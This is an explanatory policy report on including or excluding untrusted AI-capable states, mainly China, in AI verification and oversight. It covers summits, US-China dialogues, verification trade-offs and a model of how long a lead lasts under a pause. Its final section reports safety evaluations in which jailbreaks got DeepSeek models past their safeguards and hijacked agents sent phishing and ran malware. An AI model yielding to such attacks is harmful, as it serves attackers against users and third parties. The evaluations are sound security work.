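# Should Untrusted AI-Capable States Be Included in AI Verification and Oversight, or Kept Out?

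## What does it mean to include or exclude a state?

Companies in a few countries build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and those countries' governments do not all trust one another. Anyone who wants to limit or oversee the technology across borders therefore has to decide which states to include, and on what terms. For example, if the United States and China agreed to cap the size of the AI systems their companies may train, they would have to decide whether each country's inspectors could enter the other's data centres.

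Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, propose roughly this kind of agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the design because the parties don't trust each other. If the two governments refuse each other's inspectors, each must take the other's word or rely on what it can observe from outside. Admitting inspectors would bring a rival power's officials close to hardware and software that both sides treat as strategic.

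Such inspectors could also get more access than independent evaluators are entitled to in their own countries. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but no rule gives independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory while a model is being trained. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed such an arrangement in the United States, but no regulation requires it.

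### The basic terms

A regime is a set of agreed rules together with the bodies and procedures that apply them. Monitoring means collecting information about what a state is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping a commitment. For example, photographing a new data centre by satellite is monitoring, but verifying that nobody has trained a forbidden model inside it requires more evidence than the photograph.

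*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral from cooperative methods. A state can use its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing without asking permission; arms-control negotiators call these national technical means. Cooperative verification needs a "Prover", which tries to show that it is complying, and a "Verifier", which weighs the evidence. Under a US-China limit on training, each state would play both roles. The paper argues that unilateral methods do little to verify compliance with rules about computation, because no state can reliably see from outside what another state's chips are computing. Cooperative methods face what the paper calls the transparency-security trade-off, because inspection open enough to prove compliance may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets.

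Compute means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI models, and the processing power those chips provide. Negotiators are interested in compute because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology to named countries or buyers.

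A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer may keep it on the company's own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet through an API. Or the developer may publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run or alter and nobody can recall. API access was the most common form of release for 2025 models, used for 45 of 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and unrestricted open weights came second. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, doesn't require access to the parameters, so any customer who can collect enough answers can attempt it.

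### Three roles, which come apart

Including a state in a regime means giving it one or more of three roles: being bound by the rules, taking part in checks and decisions, and receiving benefits such as technology. Excluding a state means denying it one or more of these roles, and a state can also exclude itself by declining one. People who disagree about "including China" often have different roles in mind.

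Some older regimes include states without giving them a vote on every decision. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for secret weapons work and whose Board of Governors decides whether to refer a case to the UN Security Council. The Board has 35 seats, 13 of which go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The agency had 178 members when the paper was written, so 143 of them had no vote on the Board at any one time, though they could still receive the agency's help with civilian nuclear energy.

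Iran accepted limits and inspections under its 2015 nuclear deal, and in exchange the other parties lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought its sanctions back. Iran kept to the limits for a while afterward, as IAEA reports confirmed, so it carried the obligations without much of the reward. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls by consensus. Other members have accused it of blocking updates to the control lists, yet Russia is itself subject to American chip controls, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

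China today talks to Washington about AI but cannot buy the best American chips. In September 2026, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

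| Case | Bound by rules | Part in checks and decisions | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA member off the Board | Yes | No Board vote | Yes |
| Iran, 2018–19 | Yes | Party to the deal | Mostly withdrawn |
| Russia in Wassenaar | Loosely | Can block | No top US chips |
| China in talks with the US | Pledges only | Talks only | Second-tier chips |
| Any user of open-weight models | No | No | Yes |

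States also choose to give up individual roles. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. It suspended its participation the following February but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. China has similarly turned down a benefit, access to the H200. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the chip as Chinese firms try to build their own.

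### From no contact to joint development

There are several steps between excluding a state and building AI with it. The first is dialogue, in which governments exchange views without taking on obligations. The talks on advanced AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 began at this step. The next is incident warning, in which each side agrees to tell the other when something has gone badly wrong. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* outlines a version with a coordinating group, technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, and a joint review after each incident.

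Sharing testing methods goes a little further. Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would have to show the other how it tests models, but not the models themselves. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel," which it describes as modest and pragmatic.

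Mutual inspection is a much larger step, since it puts one state's people or instruments near another's machines. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on it together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two governments could turn broad safety goals into claims specific enough to check. They say the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The most inclusive option is joint development, in which states combine chips, money or staff in a common project.

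This sequence mostly runs from easy to hard politically, but the order of difficulty is different for verification. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because members of a joint institution can see what happens to their contributions. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, but that five years of serious effort could change this. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. These are expert judgments about systems that nobody has yet built at scale, so the five-year figure is a rough estimate.

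States can also make promises without any verification. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported that, according to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This is a kind of rule, and it covers the area where Harack and colleagues think verification is hardest.

### Which states are AI-capable

An AI-capable state is one whose companies or agencies can train, or could soon train, models close to the most advanced in the world. It is untrusted if the other parties will not accept its promises without evidence, and it is a holdout if it is not bound by limits that others have accepted.

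Few states meet the first definition. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The list is hand-picked and a model with authors in two countries can count twice, so the ranking matters more than the exact numbers. The United States and China were closer in model quality than in number of models. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

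China looks nearly equal to the United States in models but a distant second in compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, finds that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese firm Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Which comparison matters depends on the rule under discussion, since a cap on training runs concerns compute and a ban on publishing a dangerous model concerns the models themselves.

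China dominates the debate because it is both highly capable and a rival of the leading power. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent describing the United States and China as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". South Korea, France, Canada and Britain are American allies. Russia is distrusted enough to count, but it is not in Stanford HAI's chart and comes up mainly because of its long record in arms control.

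The Gulf states and India are harder to place because they matter as sites for data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data centres totalling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India, though projects announced on this scale are often delayed. The United States extended its chip controls to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2023. Part of the difficulty, as Heim explains, is that AI chips can be used remotely, so a company under American restrictions can rent a data centre's computing power from another country.

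### Distrust in both directions

"Untrusted" describes a relationship between states, and the American and Chinese governments each doubt the other. American officials point to the conduct of Chinese firms. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, roughly a third of the country's compute. Bessent has also spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The smuggling is evidence that Chinese buyers evade American law, but it is weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government would honour a limit it had accepted, since it never agreed to the export controls.

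China also has reasons to demand evidence before accepting American promises, just as an American negotiator would demand it of China. The United States left the Iran deal although inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance; the Trump administration objected that the deal did too little about Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and its regional conflicts. Wasil and colleagues record that Washington also rejected a method for verifying the ban on biological weapons, out of concern for companies' proprietary information. More recently, after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced talks on AI as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no parallel statement for some time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the mismatch telling.

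### Legitimacy, leverage and access

Three tests help to compare the options, and each asks about a different effect.

A regime is legitimate when the states it binds or affects accept its right to make and apply its rules. Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, all countries should be able to take part in governing AI and share in its benefits (collected in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). A regime that the United States and its allies ran alone would fail that standard. But Washington has to accept a regime too, and at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

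Leverage is the ability of other states to change the distrusted state's conduct by offering or withholding something it wants. Chips are the usual example. How much leverage they provide depends on how badly China needs them, and the evidence is mixed. Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 chip have been few, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

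The third test is access to dangerous capabilities, meaning anything that would let the distrusted state do serious harm it could not do before. This includes chips, model parameters and know-how, such as an evaluation that reveals how to get weapons advice from a model. An excluded state can still get some access through open-weight models, distillation and smuggling.

A single measure can do well on one test and badly on another. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies. If it works, it reduces China's access to computing power, and it gives Washington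 something to trade away later. But it also burdens five countries outside the dispute, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Reciprocal inspections of data centres would give both governments a reason to regard the limit as fair, and a state that values its right to inspect could lose that right by cheating. But the inspectors might also learn details of how the other country trains its best models and take them home.

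## Which AI arrangements include China now, and which leave it out?

China takes part in several international AI arrangements, mostly by joining talks. It has joined Western governments in a few political promises, and it has agreed with the United States to exchange views and set up a channel for incidents. It is outside the main network in which the United States and its partners compare methods of testing AI models. None of these arrangements lets other governments check China's AI activities or lets China check theirs.

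### The Bletchley invitation

The British government invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak answered that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

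China attended part of the summit, sending Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. It joined 27 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Britain therefore included China in describing the risks but not in testing, the work closest to oversight. The testing plan was voluntary, so China lost no formal right by not taking part, but the other governments would gain testing experience that Chinese officials would not.

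### Geneva and Lima

Later that month, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside in California and authorised talks between their governments. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China took part as an equal, but neither government accepted an obligation or received anything from the other. The two governments give different reasons for why no second round took place.

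In the American account of the Geneva talks, a large US delegation arrived with high hopes of discussing runaway AI, but the Chinese officials treated the subject as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees a "trap" in any American proposal to restrict a capability. He also thinks Chinese leaders found the loss of control over AI too abstract and not very relevant to how China was using the technology. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China is really uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its risks.

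The Chinese account, in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), dates the failure later. It describes the Geneva exchanges as in-depth, professional and constructive, and says the process stalled because the second round never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025.

Both accounts could be mostly right, because the American one explains why Geneva produced nothing and the Chinese one explains why nobody tried again in 2025. Sullivan supports the Chinese account of 2025, saying he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found them not particularly interested. But the change of president can't fully explain the lack of a second round, since eight months passed between Geneva and Trump's inauguration without one.

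The two governments did reach one understanding in that time, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording Fudan University gives is narrower. Command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. A state could use AI in both and still keep its promise, as long as a person made the final decision.

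The Lima understanding bound China and the United States in the same way, by a political promise. Neither side gained a way to check the other's nuclear systems, and it's hard to imagine either allowing it. Sullivan values the understanding mainly as a precedent, because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

### Parallel institutions

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco a few days after the Lima meeting by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes are public bodies that study and test advanced models, and the network lets them compare methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom and the United States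 had already dropped the word "safety" from their own institutes' names.

China was not a founding member of the network, so it had none of the three roles. The founders included Kenya but not China, which has the second-largest AI industry, so they did not choose members on capability alone. China may have been left out partly because it had no national institute to send in 2024. The network cannot bind its members, so staying outside did not exempt China from any rules. But China had no part in working out how to test models, which could matter a great deal if governments later turn those methods into standards.

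China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA brings together existing Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes, whereas the British institute is part of the government and has its own technical staff. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a contact in China, but an agreement with it would not commit the Chinese state as an agreement with a ministry would.

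In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a body to promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and coordinate rules and standards. China would be a founder and host, and other states would decide whether to join. The organization's stated aims do not include inspecting laboratories or data centres.

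At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Partner states can expect some of the benefits of Chinese technology. The network of institutes was not set up to provide those benefits, but it is better placed to test a dangerous model. Because the two groupings offer their members different things, they should not be treated as rival versions of the same regime.

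### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments used the visit to restart official talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times traces the change in Washington to Mythos, an Anthropic model with a powerful ability to break into computer systems. Its release alarmed both governments, and American officials began to explore an emergency channel before the trip. Still, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said at the time that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among US policymakers.

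This may help explain why Washington was slow to match China's announcement of the talks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and even the return of American poultry to the Chinese market, but it doesn't mention AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced the government-to-government dialogue two days later, on 19 May.

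American officials did talk about AI in interviews. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University sees this as a way to shift the discussion from the two states' rivalry to a threat they share.

Bessent's version would give China the unusual role of helping to keep AI from terrorists and criminals. This is easier to accept because it is closer to policing others than to submitting to checks on a promise to limit its own training runs. If both governments were serious, though, Beijing would still have to consider what Chinese companies publish, and Washington what American companies publish, because a criminal can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else.

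It's also unclear how much say Bessent wanted China to have. In another interview, he said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". On those terms, China could take part in a dialogue without helping to write the rules.

### The September agreement

The first session of the new dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the session on 21 September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng co-chaired it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News group, Taiwan).

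These two men also lead the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. The ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under that mechanism, which leaves Geneva as a separate, abandoned track. This arrangement helps because the trade talks are held often and senior people lead them. But it also puts AI safety alongside the dispute over chips, which the Chinese delegation steered the conversation toward in Geneva. A quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

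Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after the 28 partnerships signed in July, Asia Times reports. That probably doesn't explain how the talks began, because American officials were already exploring a channel in May, two months before the Shanghai conference.

After the state visit of 23 to 25 September, both governments published written outcomes that nearly match on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The seventh item on the Chinese list, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose. Both governments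 also announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The two governments differ more visibly over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI" in its own text. The difference is harmless so far because Trump uses the new term for the whole technology, but it could cause trouble in a binding agreement. Many people understand superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than any human, and by that definition an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident".

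Neither government has settled what counts as an incident. The White House fact sheet doesn't define the term, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, although the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if an AI agent at a Chinese company broke into an American firm's servers and the Chinese company stopped it within an hour, nothing in either text determines whether Beijing should call Washington. A government could therefore stay silent about a serious accident without breaking a promise.

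China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also described a commitment that is missing from both lists. He said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent said something similar in May about non-state actors. The two governments seem to find it easiest to agree on misuse by third parties, probably because neither has to admit that its own laboratories are a danger.

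China now has a standing dialogue with the United States and the prospect of US warnings, which the Geneva talks did not provide. It co-chairs the dialogue and has as much say over the agenda as the United States. Neither country accepted limits on what its companies may build.

The Korea Times took the reference to November to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The governments later scheduled the dialogue for 27 November, eight days after the presidents met. Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations had begun, and the two teams discussed the agenda, topics and attendees over several rounds, according to 聯合新聞網.

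### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting with little progress on technology. George Chen, a consultant who was in the city for the summit, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

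The most specific result on AI was the understanding about human involvement in military decisions. In a television interview the next day, Bessent presented it as one of the trip's major achievements, but his descriptions of it vary. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him as saying both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

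These are very different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and an AI system then chooses each target by itself. The general has kept the rule about major operations, because a human launched the attack, but has broken the rule about any military decision, because no human helped choose the targets. Negotiators would need to know which rule the presidents meant before they could discuss how to verify it.

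In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026, drawing on Xinhua). This is consistent with Bessent's account, but it is a general principle and doesn't mention the military. The evidence for an agreement on military AI is therefore Bessent's spoken account, not a written statement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

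The September agreement is better documented than the Shenzhen understanding, since each government published its own text and the two can be compared. If the United States accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, Beijing could reply that it had only endorsed human control in general. A later American administration could likewise say that it had inherited a remark in an interview, not a commitment.

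The two militaries also have a plan that could turn out to be more concrete. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. The memorandum is not specifically about AI and is separate from the channel for AI incidents. A military accident involving AI might therefore fall under both arrangements or, until someone defines "incident", under neither.

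### Both governments have kept their distance

Western states largely decided whether to admit China to the Bletchley summit and the network of institutes. That description fits the other arrangements less well, because the United States has also refused to join some. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined.

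The Trump administration has since made this a principle. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, Stan reports. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules at Shenzhen, warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

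Trump had been just as wary in September. Even as he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he hesitated to put further restraints on AI, saying that he wanted the United States to stay ahead. A leader who thinks this way will accept warnings about accidents, which require him to give up little, but will see a shared limit as helping the country in second place.

China is more willing than the United States to endorse international rules in general, but it has been no more willing to accept a limit on its own development. None of the eight September outcomes would slow a Chinese laboratory. When the Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue in May, it called on the two countries to promote the development of AI as well as its governance. If Sullivan is right about the "trap", Beijing suspects that any limit proposed by the leading country would keep China behind.

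The gap between the two countries gives each a reason to avoid limits. Including China in a stricter regime would therefore require persuading Washington to offer membership and Beijing to accept it. At the end of November 2026, neither government was asking for a regime with inspections.

The table uses "pledge" for a political promise without legal force.

| Arrangement | Is China bound? | Its part in checks and decisions | Benefits to China | Is anything verified? |
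|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Pledge | Joined the declaration; outside the testing agreement | A place in the discussion | No |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | No | Equal partner in talks | Exchange of views | No |
| Lima nuclear understanding, 2024 | Pledge | No joint body | The same pledge from the US | No |
| Network of institutes, since 2024 | No | Not a founding member | None | Members test models, not governments' promises |
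| CnAISDA, since 2025 | No | Chinese institutions run it | Contact with foreign institutes | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed 2025 | Depends on its rules | Founder and intended host | Influence over rules and standards | Not among the stated aims |
| SI Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed to talk and to set up the channel | Co-chair | Exchange of views; possible warnings | No |
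| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 | Pledge, according to Bessent | No joint body announced | The same pledge from the US | No method announced |

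## Can limits on dangerous AI hold if a capable state stays outside them?

Suppose the United States and its allies agreed to limit dangerous AI development and China did not. The value of their agreement would depend on the kind of harm it targeted and how long Chinese companies needed to reach the point where the others had stopped.

### The coverage argument

Many harms can be reduced even if only some countries or companies take part. If half the world's factories cut their pollution, for example, the air gets cleaner. But other harms depend on the least careful actor capable of causing them. A single laboratory could publish a model that helps people make a dangerous virus, however careful every other laboratory is. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), calls these weakest-link problems. One of his examples is smallpox, which could have spread again from the last country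 that failed to stamp it out.

The coverage argument for including China is that a limit restrains only the states that accept it, so a limit on a weakest-link harm has to cover every state that could cause the harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) concludes that a halt must extend to all countries, because otherwise only the cautious ones would stop.

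A partial limit can still be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and Chinese laboratories independently have the same chance. The combined risk is 9.75 per cent, and an American limit that eliminated the American risk would reduce it to 5 per cent. But if the American risk were 1 per cent and the Chinese risk 9 per cent, the same limit would only reduce the total from 9.9 to 9 per cent. The case for including China therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from Chinese laboratories. They are probably the smaller source of danger from the most advanced systems today, because they are behind, but they would become the larger source if American laboratories stopped and they continued.

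### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of the holdout and slows to a fraction s of its normal pace, while the holdout does not slow. Each month, the holdout makes one month of progress and the leader makes s months, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s months per month and lasts L/(1 − s) months.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. With an eight-month lead (L = 8), a full pause would use up the lead in 8 months, and slowing to half pace would use it up in 16. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. With a 24-month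 lead, American companies could work at half pace for 48 months before the lead ran out.

If a leader slows down until its rival catches up, the total delay equals its lead, whatever pace it chooses. At half pace, a leader with an eight-month lead makes eight months of progress in 16 months, so it ends up eight months behind its original schedule. A full pause would delay it by the same amount. Half pace may suit safety researchers who learn most from working with new models, while a full pause suits those who want more time before a more capable model exists.

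These figures also hold only if the leader is willing to give up its whole lead. A government that insisted on staying at least four months ahead could pause for only four of the eight months.

### When the follower depends on the leader

The calculation assumes that the holdout's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. This is doubtful, because Chinese companies owe some of their progress to American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens (the units of data that models process) from American models, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. This extraction, known as distillation, would yield less once American models stopped improving.

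Let d be the share of the holdout's pace that depends on the leader's. If the leader slows to s, the holdout slows to (1 − d) + ds, and the lead lasts L/[(1 − d)(1 − s)] months. When d is one half, every lead lasts twice as long as in the simple calculation. When d is 1, the holdout slows as much as the leader does and never catches up.

| Lead | Leader's pace | Lead lasts if the holdout is independent | Lead lasts if half its pace depends on the leader |
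|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Full pause | 8 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | Half pace | 16 months | 32 months |
| 24 months | Full pause | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | Half pace | 48 months | 96 months |

The value of d is hard to estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about 7 months to an American lead of about 8. This suggests that copying matters considerably, but the estimate covers only how far behind Chinese companies would be, not how fast they would move with nothing new to copy. American companies also have an interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying.

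Chinese companies' dependence on American models would probably also change during a pause. They could keep learning from existing models for a while, so they might catch up almost as fast as before and slow down only when they drew level. In that case, a pause would carry less risk of American companies being overtaken than of their losing the lead.

The holdout could also speed up. China might see an American pause as its best chance to get ahead, and put more money and chips into its AI laboratories. If this made Chinese companies 25 per cent faster, an eight-month American lead would last only 6.4 months under a full pause.

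Another assumption is that both countries normally advance at the same pace. This could stop being true if AI systems take over much of AI research, which IFP thinks is plausible but uncertain. IFP proposes slowing only the automated research that poses severe risks and moving chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of AI. It expects progress under such a limit could still be much faster than today's. If automation let American laboratories advance three times as fast as Chinese ones, the American laboratories could slow to a third of their potential speed and keep their lead indefinitely.

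This is the most promising way for a limit to survive without China, but it depends on American companies keeping their models secure. IFP says the companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced, state-backed hackers from stealing model parameters. A successful theft could wipe out most of the lead at once, even if the leader had set its pace carefully.

### What a holdout can release

A state outside a limit can weaken it without overtaking the states inside. American companies may keep a model with dangerous capabilities behind safeguards, but if a Chinese company later publishes the parameters of a similar model, those safeguards will only have delayed the spread of those capabilities. Chinese companies publish strong models, and their government encourages it. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to Scientific American's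 *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Anthropic supports its warning about Chinese models with a result from CAISI, which is part of NIST. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

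Anthropic reports the 94 per cent figure correctly, but it competes with DeepSeek and has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. The US government was not neutral either, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". These interests are no reason to reject the measurements, but the 94 per cent figure is for one model from 2025, and newer tests show more mixed results.

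CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the Beijing company Z.ai released it in June. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working exploits and weren't framed as openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

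DeepSeek's safeguards still look weak. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly. But low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested, and a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. The contrast with GLM-5.2 suggests that a Chinese developer can do better than DeepSeek has, and that the safeguards of Chinese models shouldn't be judged as a group.

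For an open-weight model, the refusal rate matters less than what the model can do. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its tendency to refuse, so CAISI treats its tests of GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. The same is true of American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI used for comparison in 2025.

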